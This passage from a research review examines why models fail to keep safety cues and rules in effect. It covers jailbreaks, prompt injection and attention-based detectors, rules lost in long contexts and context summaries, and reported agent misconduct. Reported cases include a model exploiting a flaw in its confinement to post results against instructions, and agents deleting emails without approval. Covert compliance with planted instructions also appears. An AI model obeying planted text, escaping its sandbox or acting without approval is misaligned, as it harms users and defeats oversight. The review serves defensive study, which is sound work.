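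Lost attention could explain why the distinction weakens, because only attention carries information from one token to another. But the information might also arrive and then lose its effect. Each layer also contains a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately and has no attention weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced the outputs of selected parts with outputs from prompts that lacked one segment of the role-play. For one segment, replacing three attention heads reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points. For another, replacing a feed-forward module produced the largest reduction, 33.3 points. Attention share alone is therefore unlikely to account for these jailbreaks.

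In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reject dilution as the explanation for a related result. On 100 harmful requests, jailbreak text raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance from 5% to 27%. The researchers scored each prompt's harmfulness from the attention that its last token gave to a short probe in the system prompt. A randomly chosen successful jailbreak scored lower than a randomly chosen failed one about 78% of the time.

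The jailbreak text reduced the system section's attention share from 0.383 to 0.225, so the scores could have fallen just because the probe received less attention. Luo and colleagues checked this by dividing the probe's attention by the attention on the whole section, which always had 13 tokens. Like the ratio of request to puzzle, this cancels any loss that reduces attention to the probe and the section by the same proportion. Successful jailbreaks still scored lower, and prompt length explained only 4% of the variation in scores.

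This rules out a simple version of dilution, in which longer prompts weaken every safety signal by the same factor, but not the strong hypothesis. In the strong hypothesis the safety cue is the harmful request, and the correction applies only to attention on the system prompt. If the surrounding text had drawn attention away from the request, that could explain a low harmfulness score, and the correction would not change it. The finding also has limited generality, because it rests on 27 successful jailbreaks and because the score barely distinguished successes from failures on Mistral, which complied with most of the harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

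## Is prompt injection a form of distraction?

Prompt injection should be the best case for the strong hypothesis. Suppose an employee gives an assistant a supplier's contract that contains a planted instruction. If distraction causes the assistant to follow it, the model's attention should shift from the employee's request to the planted instruction, and that shift should determine what the assistant does. Researchers have found the shift in several open models, but its link to the models' behaviour is weaker.

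### The distraction effect

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, gave Llama 3 8B an instruction, such as correcting the grammar of a text, followed by the text. In some inputs, the text contained a planted instruction to do something else. The researchers measured the attention from the last input token to the original instruction, just before the model wrote its first word.

When the text contained a planted instruction, certain attention heads gave much less of their attention to the original instruction and shifted it to the planted one. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect. They also found that, across several types of attack, the more successful types left less total attention on the original instruction. Differences in wording and length could also produce that ranking, as with the comparison of five kinds of jailbreak.

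To find the heads that show the effect, they took 30 random sentences written by GPT-4 and made a second version of each with a simple planted instruction. For every head, they calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the original instruction's attention share in both versions. They kept a head only if

`mean(normal) − 4 × SD(normal) > mean(attacked) + 4 × SD(attacked)`

Suppose an attention head gives the instruction an average of 0.60 of its attention in normal inputs and 0.20 in attacked ones. If the standard deviation is 0.04 in both, the head qualifies, because four standard deviations below the normal average (0.44) is still higher than four above the attacked average (0.36). If the standard deviation is 0.06, those values become 0.36 and 0.44, and the head does not qualify. About 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B qualify, or roughly three out of 1,024.

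The focus score is the average attention share of the original instruction across the selected heads:

`focus score = (sum of the instruction's shares in the selected heads) / (number of selected heads)`

Attention Tracker flags an input as an attack if its focus score is below a chosen threshold. The model computes its attention weights anyway, so the check adds very little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals. For closed models, usually only the developer has that access.

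### How well the score detects planted instructions

Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Attention Tracker scored 0.99 to 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, a set of five language tasks with planted instructions, and 0.97 to 0.99 on a smaller dataset from the company deepset. Using every attention head in Llama 3 8B, instead of only the selected ones, lowered the deepset score from 0.99 to 0.82.

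When the researchers kept the instruction the same and lengthened the ordinary text after it, the focus score fell only slightly. A short planted line could therefore lower the score more than a lot of ordinary text did. This fits competition much better than dilution, and it resembles the earlier finding that a few rival statements harm retrieval more than long neutral text.

The deepset inputs contain no original instruction, so Hung and colleagues had to supply one. Detection on Qwen2 worked almost as well (0.97) when this "instruction" was either a meaningless string of letters or a remark that today is Tuesday. Neither gives the model a task to neglect, so the score may respond to the presence of an instruction in the data whether or not the model has lost track of its own task.

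### The score in agents' tool outputs

Hung and colleagues expected the selected heads to work on any dataset. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this with the same five models on data from agents, where the planted instruction sits inside an email or a tool's output. They also built a classifier, AttnDA, which weights each head separately and can treat either a fall or a rise in attention to the user's task as a sign of attack. The table shows the average AUROC across the five models.

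| Test set | Attention Tracker, original method | Attention Tracker, heads selected on similar data | AttnDA, trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short texts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tasks with several steps) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, the original method did barely better than chance. AgentDojo's tool outputs are much longer than the deepset texts, and in Llama 3 8B the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped. The formula may be part of the reason. Kawasaki and Lee point out that the released code for Attention Tracker departs from the published formula by dividing attention on the instruction by attention on the instruction and data combined. This helps by excluding attention sinks among the formatting tokens. But a long, harmless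 bank statement adds to the denominator just as injected text does, so dilution could make a normal input look like an attack.

Selecting new heads on AgentDojo hardly helped, while AttnDA did well. In Qwen2, about 42% of heads gave the user's task a larger share of attention when the tool output contained an attack. So planted instructions seem to affect attention during longer agent tasks, but they don't always shift it away from the user's task. The evidence is thin, because Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples. About a quarter of the heads in Qwen2 did not shift in a consistent direction when they resampled the data.

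### Attention also shifts when the attack fails

If the strong hypothesis is true, the model should pay less attention to the user's task when it obeys a planted instruction than when it ignores one. Most tests of Attention Tracker can't show this because they compare attacked inputs with clean ones. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separated successful attacks from those the model resisted.

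Attention Tracker detected planted instructions perfectly (AUROC 1.00) in all six open models they tested, but it also flagged the attacks that failed. When Qwen3-8B judged the sentiment of a text, it resisted 322 of 500 attacks with a weakly worded task instruction and all 500 with the two strongest wordings. Attention Tracker flagged all of these failed attacks. The focus score can therefore drop far enough for an attack to be flagged without the model obeying the planted instruction.

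The drop could still be larger when the model obeys the injected instruction. Qin and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether the model would obey, based on how each head divided its attention between the task instruction and the data. In the same sentiment task, the classifier wrongly rejected at most 12.4% of the attacks that the model would have resisted. Attacks that got past the classifier and succeeded made up at most 3.8% of all attacks. Attention before the answer therefore helps predict whether the model will obey.

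However, the information does not look like a simple loss of attention to the task. In Qwen3-8B, about 10 heads were enough to detect a planted instruction, mostly through reduced attention to the task. Predicting obedience took 100 to 300 heads, and in about half of them more attention to the task counted as a sign that the model would obey the attacker. (The direction of a single head's weight can mislead when many heads behave alike, but a roughly even split is not what the distraction account would lead one to expect.)

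*Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a case study of automatic grading, where a model grades students' answers against a rubric and one answer contains a planted instruction. Sentences in the rubric normally received attention of 0.005 to 0.015. The planted instruction lowered this by about 0.001, so the rubric kept roughly 80% to 93% of its attention, but the planted instruction received more attention than the rubric. The rubric lost more than other parts of the input, as expected if the two instructions compete for attention. If attention explains the changed grades, they may depend on which instruction receives more of it rather than on how much the rubric loses.

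### No reliable boundary between instructions and data

The main rival explanation is that models cannot reliably tell instructions from data. On this account, the assistant mails the contract because it mistakes the planted line for a legitimate instruction, no matter how much attention it pays to the employee's request. Delimiters, repeated instructions and special training are meant to make the boundary between the two clearer.

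*ASIDE* (2025) uses the separation score to directly measure the boundary between instructions and data. Researchers take 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs and add an unrelated instruction, either beside the real one or inside the data. A model scores well if it follows the extra instruction when it appears beside the real one but not when it appears inside the data. A model can fail while still completing its original task, so the score can reveal a missing boundary even when the model is not distracted.

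*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines how models internally distinguish between roles. The researchers placed identical passages of web text under five role labels and trained probes to identify the label from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers found that writing style affects the same internal signal and outweighs the label when the two conflict. A planted passage that sounds like a trusted speaker can therefore register as coming from that speaker and carry that role's authority.

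The explanations make different predictions about the employee who wants a summary:

| Explanation | Long contract with no instructions | Short contract with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The assistant drifts from the task, and more so as the contract grows | The assistant stays on task, because the request is still a large part of the context |
| Competition | Little harm, unless parts of the contract rival the request | Attention moves to the planted line, and the assistant neglects the request |
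| No reliable boundary | No hijacking, because there is nothing to obey | The assistant may obey the planted line even while it attends to the request |

Planted instructions can mislead many models even when the input is short, so dilution is very unlikely to be the main cause of prompt injection. Long neutral text can make models less accurate, but an inaccurate summary is a different failure from sending a file to a stranger. Losing track of the user's request does not explain why an assistant would send the file, since it has to read the planted instruction and act on it.

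An explanation based on competition for attention has the same gap unless it also explains why the model acts on the text it attends to. A model can also obey an attacker without neglecting the user. In one run in Rashidi (2026), *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, the agent carried out the planted action and completed the user's request.

The two explanations may describe different stages of the same failure. An attention head that detects instructions but doesn't distinguish their sources would give a planted instruction as much attention as the real one. The distraction effect would then result from the failure to separate instructions by source, and restoring attention to the user's request might leave the model just as likely to follow the planted instruction.

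### Unrelated tasks in reasoning models

If ordinary distraction were enough to explain prompt injection, an unrelated puzzle should do more harm than a plain instruction, because it gives the model something else to work on. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) embedded puzzles, from simple arithmetic to competition programming, in the inputs of six reasoning models. Each puzzle came with an instruction that conflicted with the real task, for instance by dictating an answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers also tested conflicting instructions without a puzzle. The table shows percent accuracy for three of the models.

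| Model and test | Nothing added | Conflicting instruction only | With arithmetic | With a programming problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general knowledge | 99.0 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, general knowledge | 89.2 | below 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 84.0 | 1.6 | below 1 | 12.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tool use | 55.3 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, tool use | 49.8 | 46.2 | 38.4 | 9.2 |
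| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 55.6 | 55.4 | 43.6 | 36.3 |

On general-knowledge questions, a conflicting instruction brought the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B close to zero even without the puzzle. A judge model found that DeepSeek-R1 followed the instruction in 100% of its answers and Qwen3-8B in 97%. The models were obeying the wrong instruction, which a missing boundary between instructions and data explains without distraction.

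In tool use, by contrast, the conflicting instruction alone had little effect, but adding a programming problem cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by about four fifths and Qwen3-8B's by about a third. The extra work itself seems to have caused most of the harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the structured system prompts in tool use are harder to override, which would explain why the instruction alone had little effect.

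The judge model also checked how often the added text had diverted the models. On general-knowledge questions, embedded tasks diverted Claude's reasoning in at most 9.3% of cases and its answers in at most 5.9%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 68% to 99% for reasoning and 86% to 99% for answers. An embedded programming problem diverted DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in only 18% of cases but its answers in 96%, so reasoning about the problem did not cause most of the diverted answers.

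In 46% of Claude's diverted responses and 19% of DeepSeek-R1's, the reasoning switched to the embedded task without comment. In the rest, the reasoning showed that the model had recognised the planted instruction, but the model followed it anyway. DeepSeek-R1 usually left this out of its final answer. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern covert compliance, and it made up 75% of DeepSeek-R1's diverted responses. A model that recognises that an instruction was added and still obeys it has made a mistake about which instructions have authority. However, another language model labelled the responses, and the models tested date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

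Accuracy also depended on where the planted text appeared. It fell by an average of 60.4% when the text came at the end of the user's message, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. The amount of text was the same in each position, so its share of the context cannot explain the difference.

### Blocking attention to the planted text

Simply measuring attention cannot show whether it causes a model to obey injected instructions. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in one model, Qwen3.5-27B, by masking attention to the planted text. Masking in the middle-to-late layers reversed 9 of 28 successful injections (32%), compared with 14% in earlier layers and 11% in the last ones.

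The result suggests that some of the influence of planted text passes through attention in those layers. But the study covers one model and only 28 cases, and the gap between the middle-to-late and earlier layers is five cases. Most of the successful injections also still worked after masking. The planted text may have acted through the unmasked layers, or the representations of other tokens may already have included its content.

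Even a much larger effect from masking would not show whether prompt injection works through distraction or a missing boundary. Like blocking the jailbreak suffixes, masking the planted text hides it and also frees attention for the rest of the context. Both explanations predict that a model is less likely to obey text it cannot read. A better test would leave the planted text fully visible, raise the model's attention to the user's task, and check whether it stops obeying the planted text.

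### Planted text later in an agent's run

In a small test of GPT-4o-mini, Rashidi found that the agent became harder to hijack as it worked. A simple account of dilution suggests the opposite, because each tool output makes the user's request a smaller part of the context. The test used 20 tasks, such as finding and summarising a financial report, each with a planned sequence of three tools. In separate runs, Rashidi planted the injected text in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool.

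| Tool output with the planted text | Runs that apparently reached it | Runs that followed it | Success across all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the decline occurred because GPT-4o-mini often finished the task after one or two steps and never read the planted text, not because of attention. The fourth and fifth positions were outside the planned sequence, so the agent could reach them only by making extra tool calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 was never hijacked in the same tests, but it called no tools in 9 of its 20 runs with planted text in the first output.

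Among the runs that apparently reached the planted text, the share that followed it also fell, from 12 of 18 at the first position to 6 of 19 at all later positions combined. Rashidi suggests that earlier results establish what the task is about, so a planted instruction looks more out of place. If so, the accumulated context would favour the user's real task in its competition with the planted instruction.

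The counts are too small to establish this. Rashidi used the number of tool calls an agent made to infer whether it had reached the planted text, and that number is only a rough guide. In one of the two successes at the third position, the agent had called that tool first, so the planted text did not arrive late. Tasks that lead an agent to use more tools may also differ in other ways, such as giving the agent a more specific goal.

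The result does not refute dilution either, since two or three short tool outputs add very little text, but it shows that an agent's vulnerability need not grow with every step. Neutral text helps the attacker only if it weakens the user's request more than the planted line, perhaps because the request is further back in the context. Rashidi proposes testing the effect of length on the same tasks by adding neutral tool outputs before the one that contains the planted line.

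## Why do models stop following rules in long conversations and tasks?

Jailbreaks and prompt injection need an attacker, but a model can also stop following a rule in the middle of ordinary work. Sometimes the rule is still in the context but no longer has much effect, and sometimes a summary of the earlier context has left it out. The user can't easily tell these cases apart, and the early research dealt only with the first.

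### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. To check whether a chatbot still followed its instruction at a given round, the researchers replaced the other chatbot's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program.

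In 200 conversations between two chatbots, Llama 2 70B followed its instructions less and less as the conversations went on, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. Llama 2 also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction. That instruction was never in its context, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the other chatbot's messages.

The researchers then tracked how much attention a smaller Llama 2 model gave to its system prompt. In the attention head they show, the system prompt's share fell sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply. If dilution were uniform, the share would fall steadily with every new token, no matter who wrote it. The sharp drops between turns suggest that the other speaker's words, but not the model's own, drew attention away from the system prompt, which is closer to competition than to uniform dilution.

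Li and colleagues note that this shows only that drift and lost attention occur together, so they then tested split-softmax, a method that raises attention to the system prompt. The two results also come from different models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

### How quickly a prompt fades

Attention share is an incomplete guide to a prompt's influence, because later tokens can absorb information from the prompt and pass it on. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured what remains of a prompt in the model's activations instead. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written text, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at each later token. Since the later text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. (The title refers to black holes, which keep almost no trace of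 the matter that formed them.)

For a model with L layers and prompts of at most P tokens, Xiang proves that the difference after t more tokens is at most

`C × P × (L + ln t)^(L − 1) / t`

where C is a constant that depends on the model. The division by t comes from dilution, because bounded attention scores make the prompt's total weight shrink roughly as 1/t, as in the dispersion lemma.

The logarithm appears because later tokens pass on the prompt's information, a process Xiang calls relay. If the trace of the prompt at the j-th token is proportional to 1/j, its average over t tokens is roughly proportional to (ln t)/t. Each layer after the first can repeat this averaging and add another factor of ln t, which slows the fading but cannot stop it.

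The proof assumes that attention scores are bounded, which the design of most current models guarantees. It also assumes that activations are not close to zero before each layer rescales them, because rescaling a tiny activation would magnify small differences. Xiang checked the second assumption on sample texts but did not prove it. The theorem does not cover local attention or softmax that scales with length.

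The bound is almost uninformative for trained models at today's context lengths because C is very large. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was typically 17 to 18 in the early layers, and e raised to that gap is over 20 million. The bound becomes informative only when t is far larger than P times that number, so even a ten-token prompt would have to be followed by far more than 200 million tokens.

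In trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the trace of the prompt faded in most layers roughly as 1/t^0.55 to 1/t^0.7, measured over at most 2,048 tokens. Each doubling of the text therefore removed about a third of the trace; under a 1/t law, it would have removed half. The rate hardly depended on how much the prompts differed. In Pythia-160m, the difference between two unrelated sentences faded about as fast as the difference made by changing one word.

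To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens. The bonus grew with the length of the text, enough to offset the share of attention the prompt would lose if the model attended to every token equally. In a late layer of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25, where 0 would mean no fading. When Xiang instead gave the same bonus to an equally long passage just after the prompt, as a control, the exponent fell only to 0.53. Both changes made the model worse at predicting text, raising a standard measure of its error by 16% with the prompt bonus and 10% with the control, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the slower fading.

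This is direct evidence that dilution weakens a prompt's trace, but weaker evidence about whether the model obeys the prompt. In a separate test, Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer in French and then wrote to it in English for eight turns. The model stayed in French throughout 78% of 32 conversations. A bonus that grew with length raised this to 84% or 91%, depending on its strength, and a constant bonus of the same average size raised it to 84% or 88%. These differences could be due to chance. If increasing dilution made the model switch to English, the growing bonus should have clearly outperformed the constant one.

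An instruction can also keep affecting a model's output after its trace in the activations is gone. When small models wrote freely, a simple classifier that saw only their text could identify which of two languages the prompt was in with 81% to 84% accuracy, even after 512 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method could not detect whether a detail in the prompt had been changed or the prompt had been paraphrased. Text in French makes more French likely, so the model's own output reinforces the instruction, but this doesn't happen with a rule that leaves no mark on the output.

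### Prohibitions and required actions

That difference may explain a result in Gamage's *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026). Gamage had 12 models investigate a fault in a web application through a scripted conversation. At the second turn, each model read a file with eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. At a turn between the 5th and the 25th, the user asked for a summary of the incident, and a program checked it against every rule.

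Gamage reports results for each rule in four of the models. The table shows percent compliance at turns 5 and 25, with each figure based on 30 conversations.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
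| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| No use of "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Begin with a status label | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |

The table supports a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while required actions persist. Mistral shows that contrast most clearly, since its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 20% while it performed all three required actions every time at both turns. But most prohibitions held up well, the two steepest falls involve the ban on bullet points, and Gemma broke none of the rules. Qwen usually left out the audit tag, which was a required action.

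Uniform dilution does not predict the contrast between rules in Mistral. All eight rules are in the same short file, so the attention on each should shrink by the same factor as the context grows. Uniform dilution also does not predict that compliance will ever improve, yet Nemotron followed all three required rules more often at turn 25 than at turn 5.

Dilution could still contribute if some rules need more influence on the model than others. Models often use bullet points when they summarise an incident, so a ban on them has to overcome a strong tendency. Gamage tries to control for this by comparing the ban with a requirement to include the incident number, but the two rules are matched only because Gamage labelled both "hard". The ban was already harder for Mistral at turn 5, when it followed the ban 73% of the time and the requirement 100% of the time.

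A more natural explanation is that the model copies its own earlier answers. Each time it writes the incident number, it adds an example to the context, and by turn 25 it may have more than 20 examples to copy. It could keep including the number even if the rules file no longer influenced it. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. But if the model breaks the rule against bullet points, its bulleted answer becomes an example of the prohibited behavior. Conversation history can therefore reinforce required actions while weakening prohibitions.

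Gamage agrees that repetition may help models keep performing required actions, but argues that they stop following prohibitions mainly because of lost attention. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. Gamage proposes doing so by replacing a model's earlier answers with ones that follow every rule, then testing the model late in the conversation.

Adding text also reduced compliance. In one version of the test, the models received descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, which made the context at turn 5 nearly five times as long. Compliance with the ban on bullet points at that turn was 50% in Mistral, compared with 73% without the descriptions, and 10% in Qwen, compared with 60%.

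Gamage gave two other models neutral tool descriptions of similar length to test whether the amount of text caused the harm. Gamage estimated that the amount of text accounted for 38% of the harm in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. The content of the tool descriptions accounted for the rest, which favours competition over dilution as the explanation, although Gamage calls the mechanism "attention dilution". The study did not measure attention. It also tested only formatting rules, and models might follow a ban on revealing passwords more reliably than a ban on bullet points.

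### What developers have reported

In August 2025, when OpenAI was facing a lawsuit from the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, a company spokesperson said that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The spokesperson did not explain why. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so only the effect of that training on later answers can weaken. A week later, THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that the company was working on protections that would last through long conversations and across separate ones.

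OpenAI has since made some of those changes. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to interpret a request in light of earlier warning signs. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so it is unclear how often the model still fails.

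ChatGPT can now also carry short notes about serious risks from one conversation to the next. Without these notes, a warning sign from an earlier conversation would be missing from the new context, and no change in attention could help the model detect it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after it took unwanted actions. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

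Forgetting does not seem to explain every failure. In one test, a model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions for participants to submit results through GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the software that confined it, then posted its results on GitHub. Because it followed a conflicting instruction, this looks more like competition between instructions, or a mistake about which one had authority, than dilution.

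OpenAI does not say whether the instructions its models forgot were still in the context. A run that lasts hours or days can easily exceed the context window, and the agent may then be working from a summary.

### When a summary removes the rule

Chen's *Governance Decay* tests what happens to rules in those summaries. The email assistant is one of nine test tasks. In each, the context states a rule, the agent does other work, and a user then asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's action breaks the rule. The tests covered seven models from seven developers, with 27 sessions per model in each condition.

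With the full context, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, the average violation rate rose to 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. When the context had never contained a rule, the average was 47%, which confirms that the rules had been preventing violations.

A language model also judged whether each summary still contained the rule. This check covered five of the models and included sessions in which Chen had planted text to disrupt the summary. The agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 sessions where the summary had dropped it, and in none of the 90 where the summary had kept it.

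Summaries that keep a rule might also be better in other ways, so Chen tested the rule's effect directly in GLM-5.1. A summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of sessions. When Chen restored the rule and changed nothing else, there were no violations, so the missing rule must have caused them.

The evidence against length as a cause is much weaker. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, and Chen takes this to rule out a general effect of long contexts. But 5,900 tokens is short by current standards, and Chen ran this check on only one model. In Gamage's conversations, Mistral broke the ban on bullet points about half the time by roughly 15,000 tokens, even though the rule was still in its context. A rule that isn't deleted could still lose influence later in a long session.

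Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue the work. The table shows the percentage of 15 sessions that ended in a violation.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM had looked safe in the main test mostly because its own summaries kept the rules. When it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude instead, it broke the rules in about half of its sessions. The agent also matters somewhat, although Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek did.

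The effect of compaction also depended on the kind of rule and its location. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules specific to one company, but by only 6 points for general safety norms such as not disclosing personal data, which is consistent with models learning general norms in training. Violations also rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, but did not rise when it was in a system message that the software preserved.

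As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Compacting repeatedly also led to more violations than compacting once, with the rate reaching 78% after four rounds. Chen found the same problem in existing agent software. In tests of 20 sessions each, DeepSeek-V4 broke the rules 65% to 100% of the time with three different memory tools.

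### What happens in longer tasks

*Lost in Context Compaction* tests much longer sessions. Its inbox experiment is based on an incident that Summer Yue, Meta's AI alignment director, described publicly in February 2026. Yue had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails anyway. In the experiment, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b was told to suggest emails for deletion but not delete any until told to. It obeyed in all 100 sessions until the context passed 100,000 tokens and the software compacted it. The agent then received a short message to continue, which didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. This shows that compaction can cause such a failure, though it doesn't establish that compaction caused the one Yue described.

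The summary had kept the user's rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%, close to Chen's 38%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

Before compaction, the agent obeyed a brief instruction while the context grew to about 100,000 tokens, far more than Chen's 5,900. This suggests that dilution had little effect in this case. However, the message to continue came only after compaction, so the agent had not faced the same pressure to act before then.

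Restoring the rule worked less well than it did for Chen. When the user repeated it in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session the researchers describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. If other summaries made the same change, the agent still had a task description that contradicted the restored rule.

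The researchers also placed 15 user rules in long chats, agent sessions and research tasks. The compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of the rules on average. When they used 126 requirements from programmers' bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6%. Marking a rule as important or repeating it helped, but the rule could still be lost.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports smaller losses in more capable models. In one task, agents rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation, under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. A larger share of the rules may have survived the first summary because the models were better, but the rules were also part of the original task description, whereas the inbox study mostly added unrelated rules to existing conversations. These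 figures measure what the summaries omitted, and an agent that loses a rule against cheating will not necessarily cheat.

Both studies found that summaries preserve the task better than the rules for doing it. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores were nearly the same whether the software compacted the context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, so a developer who watched only the scores would not notice that rules were disappearing. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In the inbox study's broader tests, rules about how to reach an answer were also the least likely to survive.

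Dilution may also help cause deletion, because the summariser is usually a language model that has to read the whole history. In one set of agent sessions, the methods in *Lost in Context Compaction* kept up to about 90% of rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as it grew to 100,000. Most summarisers also kept a rule more often when it appeared late in the history, close to the instruction to summarise. Both results are consistent with rules losing influence over the summariser. But the summaries stayed about the same length as the histories grew, so they had less room for each detail, and that alone could have made the summarisers leave out more rules.

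## What else could explain the same failures?

Many jailbreaks are only a few sentences long, so the harmful request makes up much of the context. A model can process such a request in full, give a relevant answer and still fail to refuse. Weaknesses in safety training could explain these failures, and perhaps some with longer jailbreaks, whereas dilution, competition and deletion are all explanations based on what happens to the cue.

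### Goals that conflict and training that falls short

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two such explanations. The first, competing objectives, occurs when a model's training goals conflict. A prompt can set predicting text and following instructions against refusing harmful requests. This is separate from competition between passages for attention. The second, mismatched generalisation, occurs when safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the rest of training. For example, a model may learn from web text to read an obscure code without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it.

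Wei and colleagues tested two leading models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, on 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the plain requests and Claude with none. Adding instructions that conflicted with refusing raised GPT-4's compliance rate to 22% in one test and 25% in another, while similar instructions without the conflict resulted in rates of 6% and 0%. Both kinds of instructions were short, so dilution is unlikely to explain the gap. Competition for attention still could, because the researchers couldn't check for it without access to the models' internals.

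The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from encoded requests. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them and Claude with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, but this was apparently because it could not read the encoding, as 91% of its answers were neither refusals nor relevant replies. Dilution does not predict this difference between the models, since an encoded request can fill most of the context.

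Training against one kind of jailbreak did not protect Claude from others. Claude refused every role-play version of 32 harmful requests, including some that often worked on GPT-4, and it even refused a harmless request in the same format. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other jailbreak methods worked.

Wei and colleagues also classify their test of "distractor" instructions as mismatched generalisation. The prompt contained many unrelated requests, and GPT-4 complied with the harmful one in 44% of cases and Claude in 47%. Safety training could have lacked such inputs, or the extra requests could have diluted the harmful one or competed with it, and the result fits each of these explanations.

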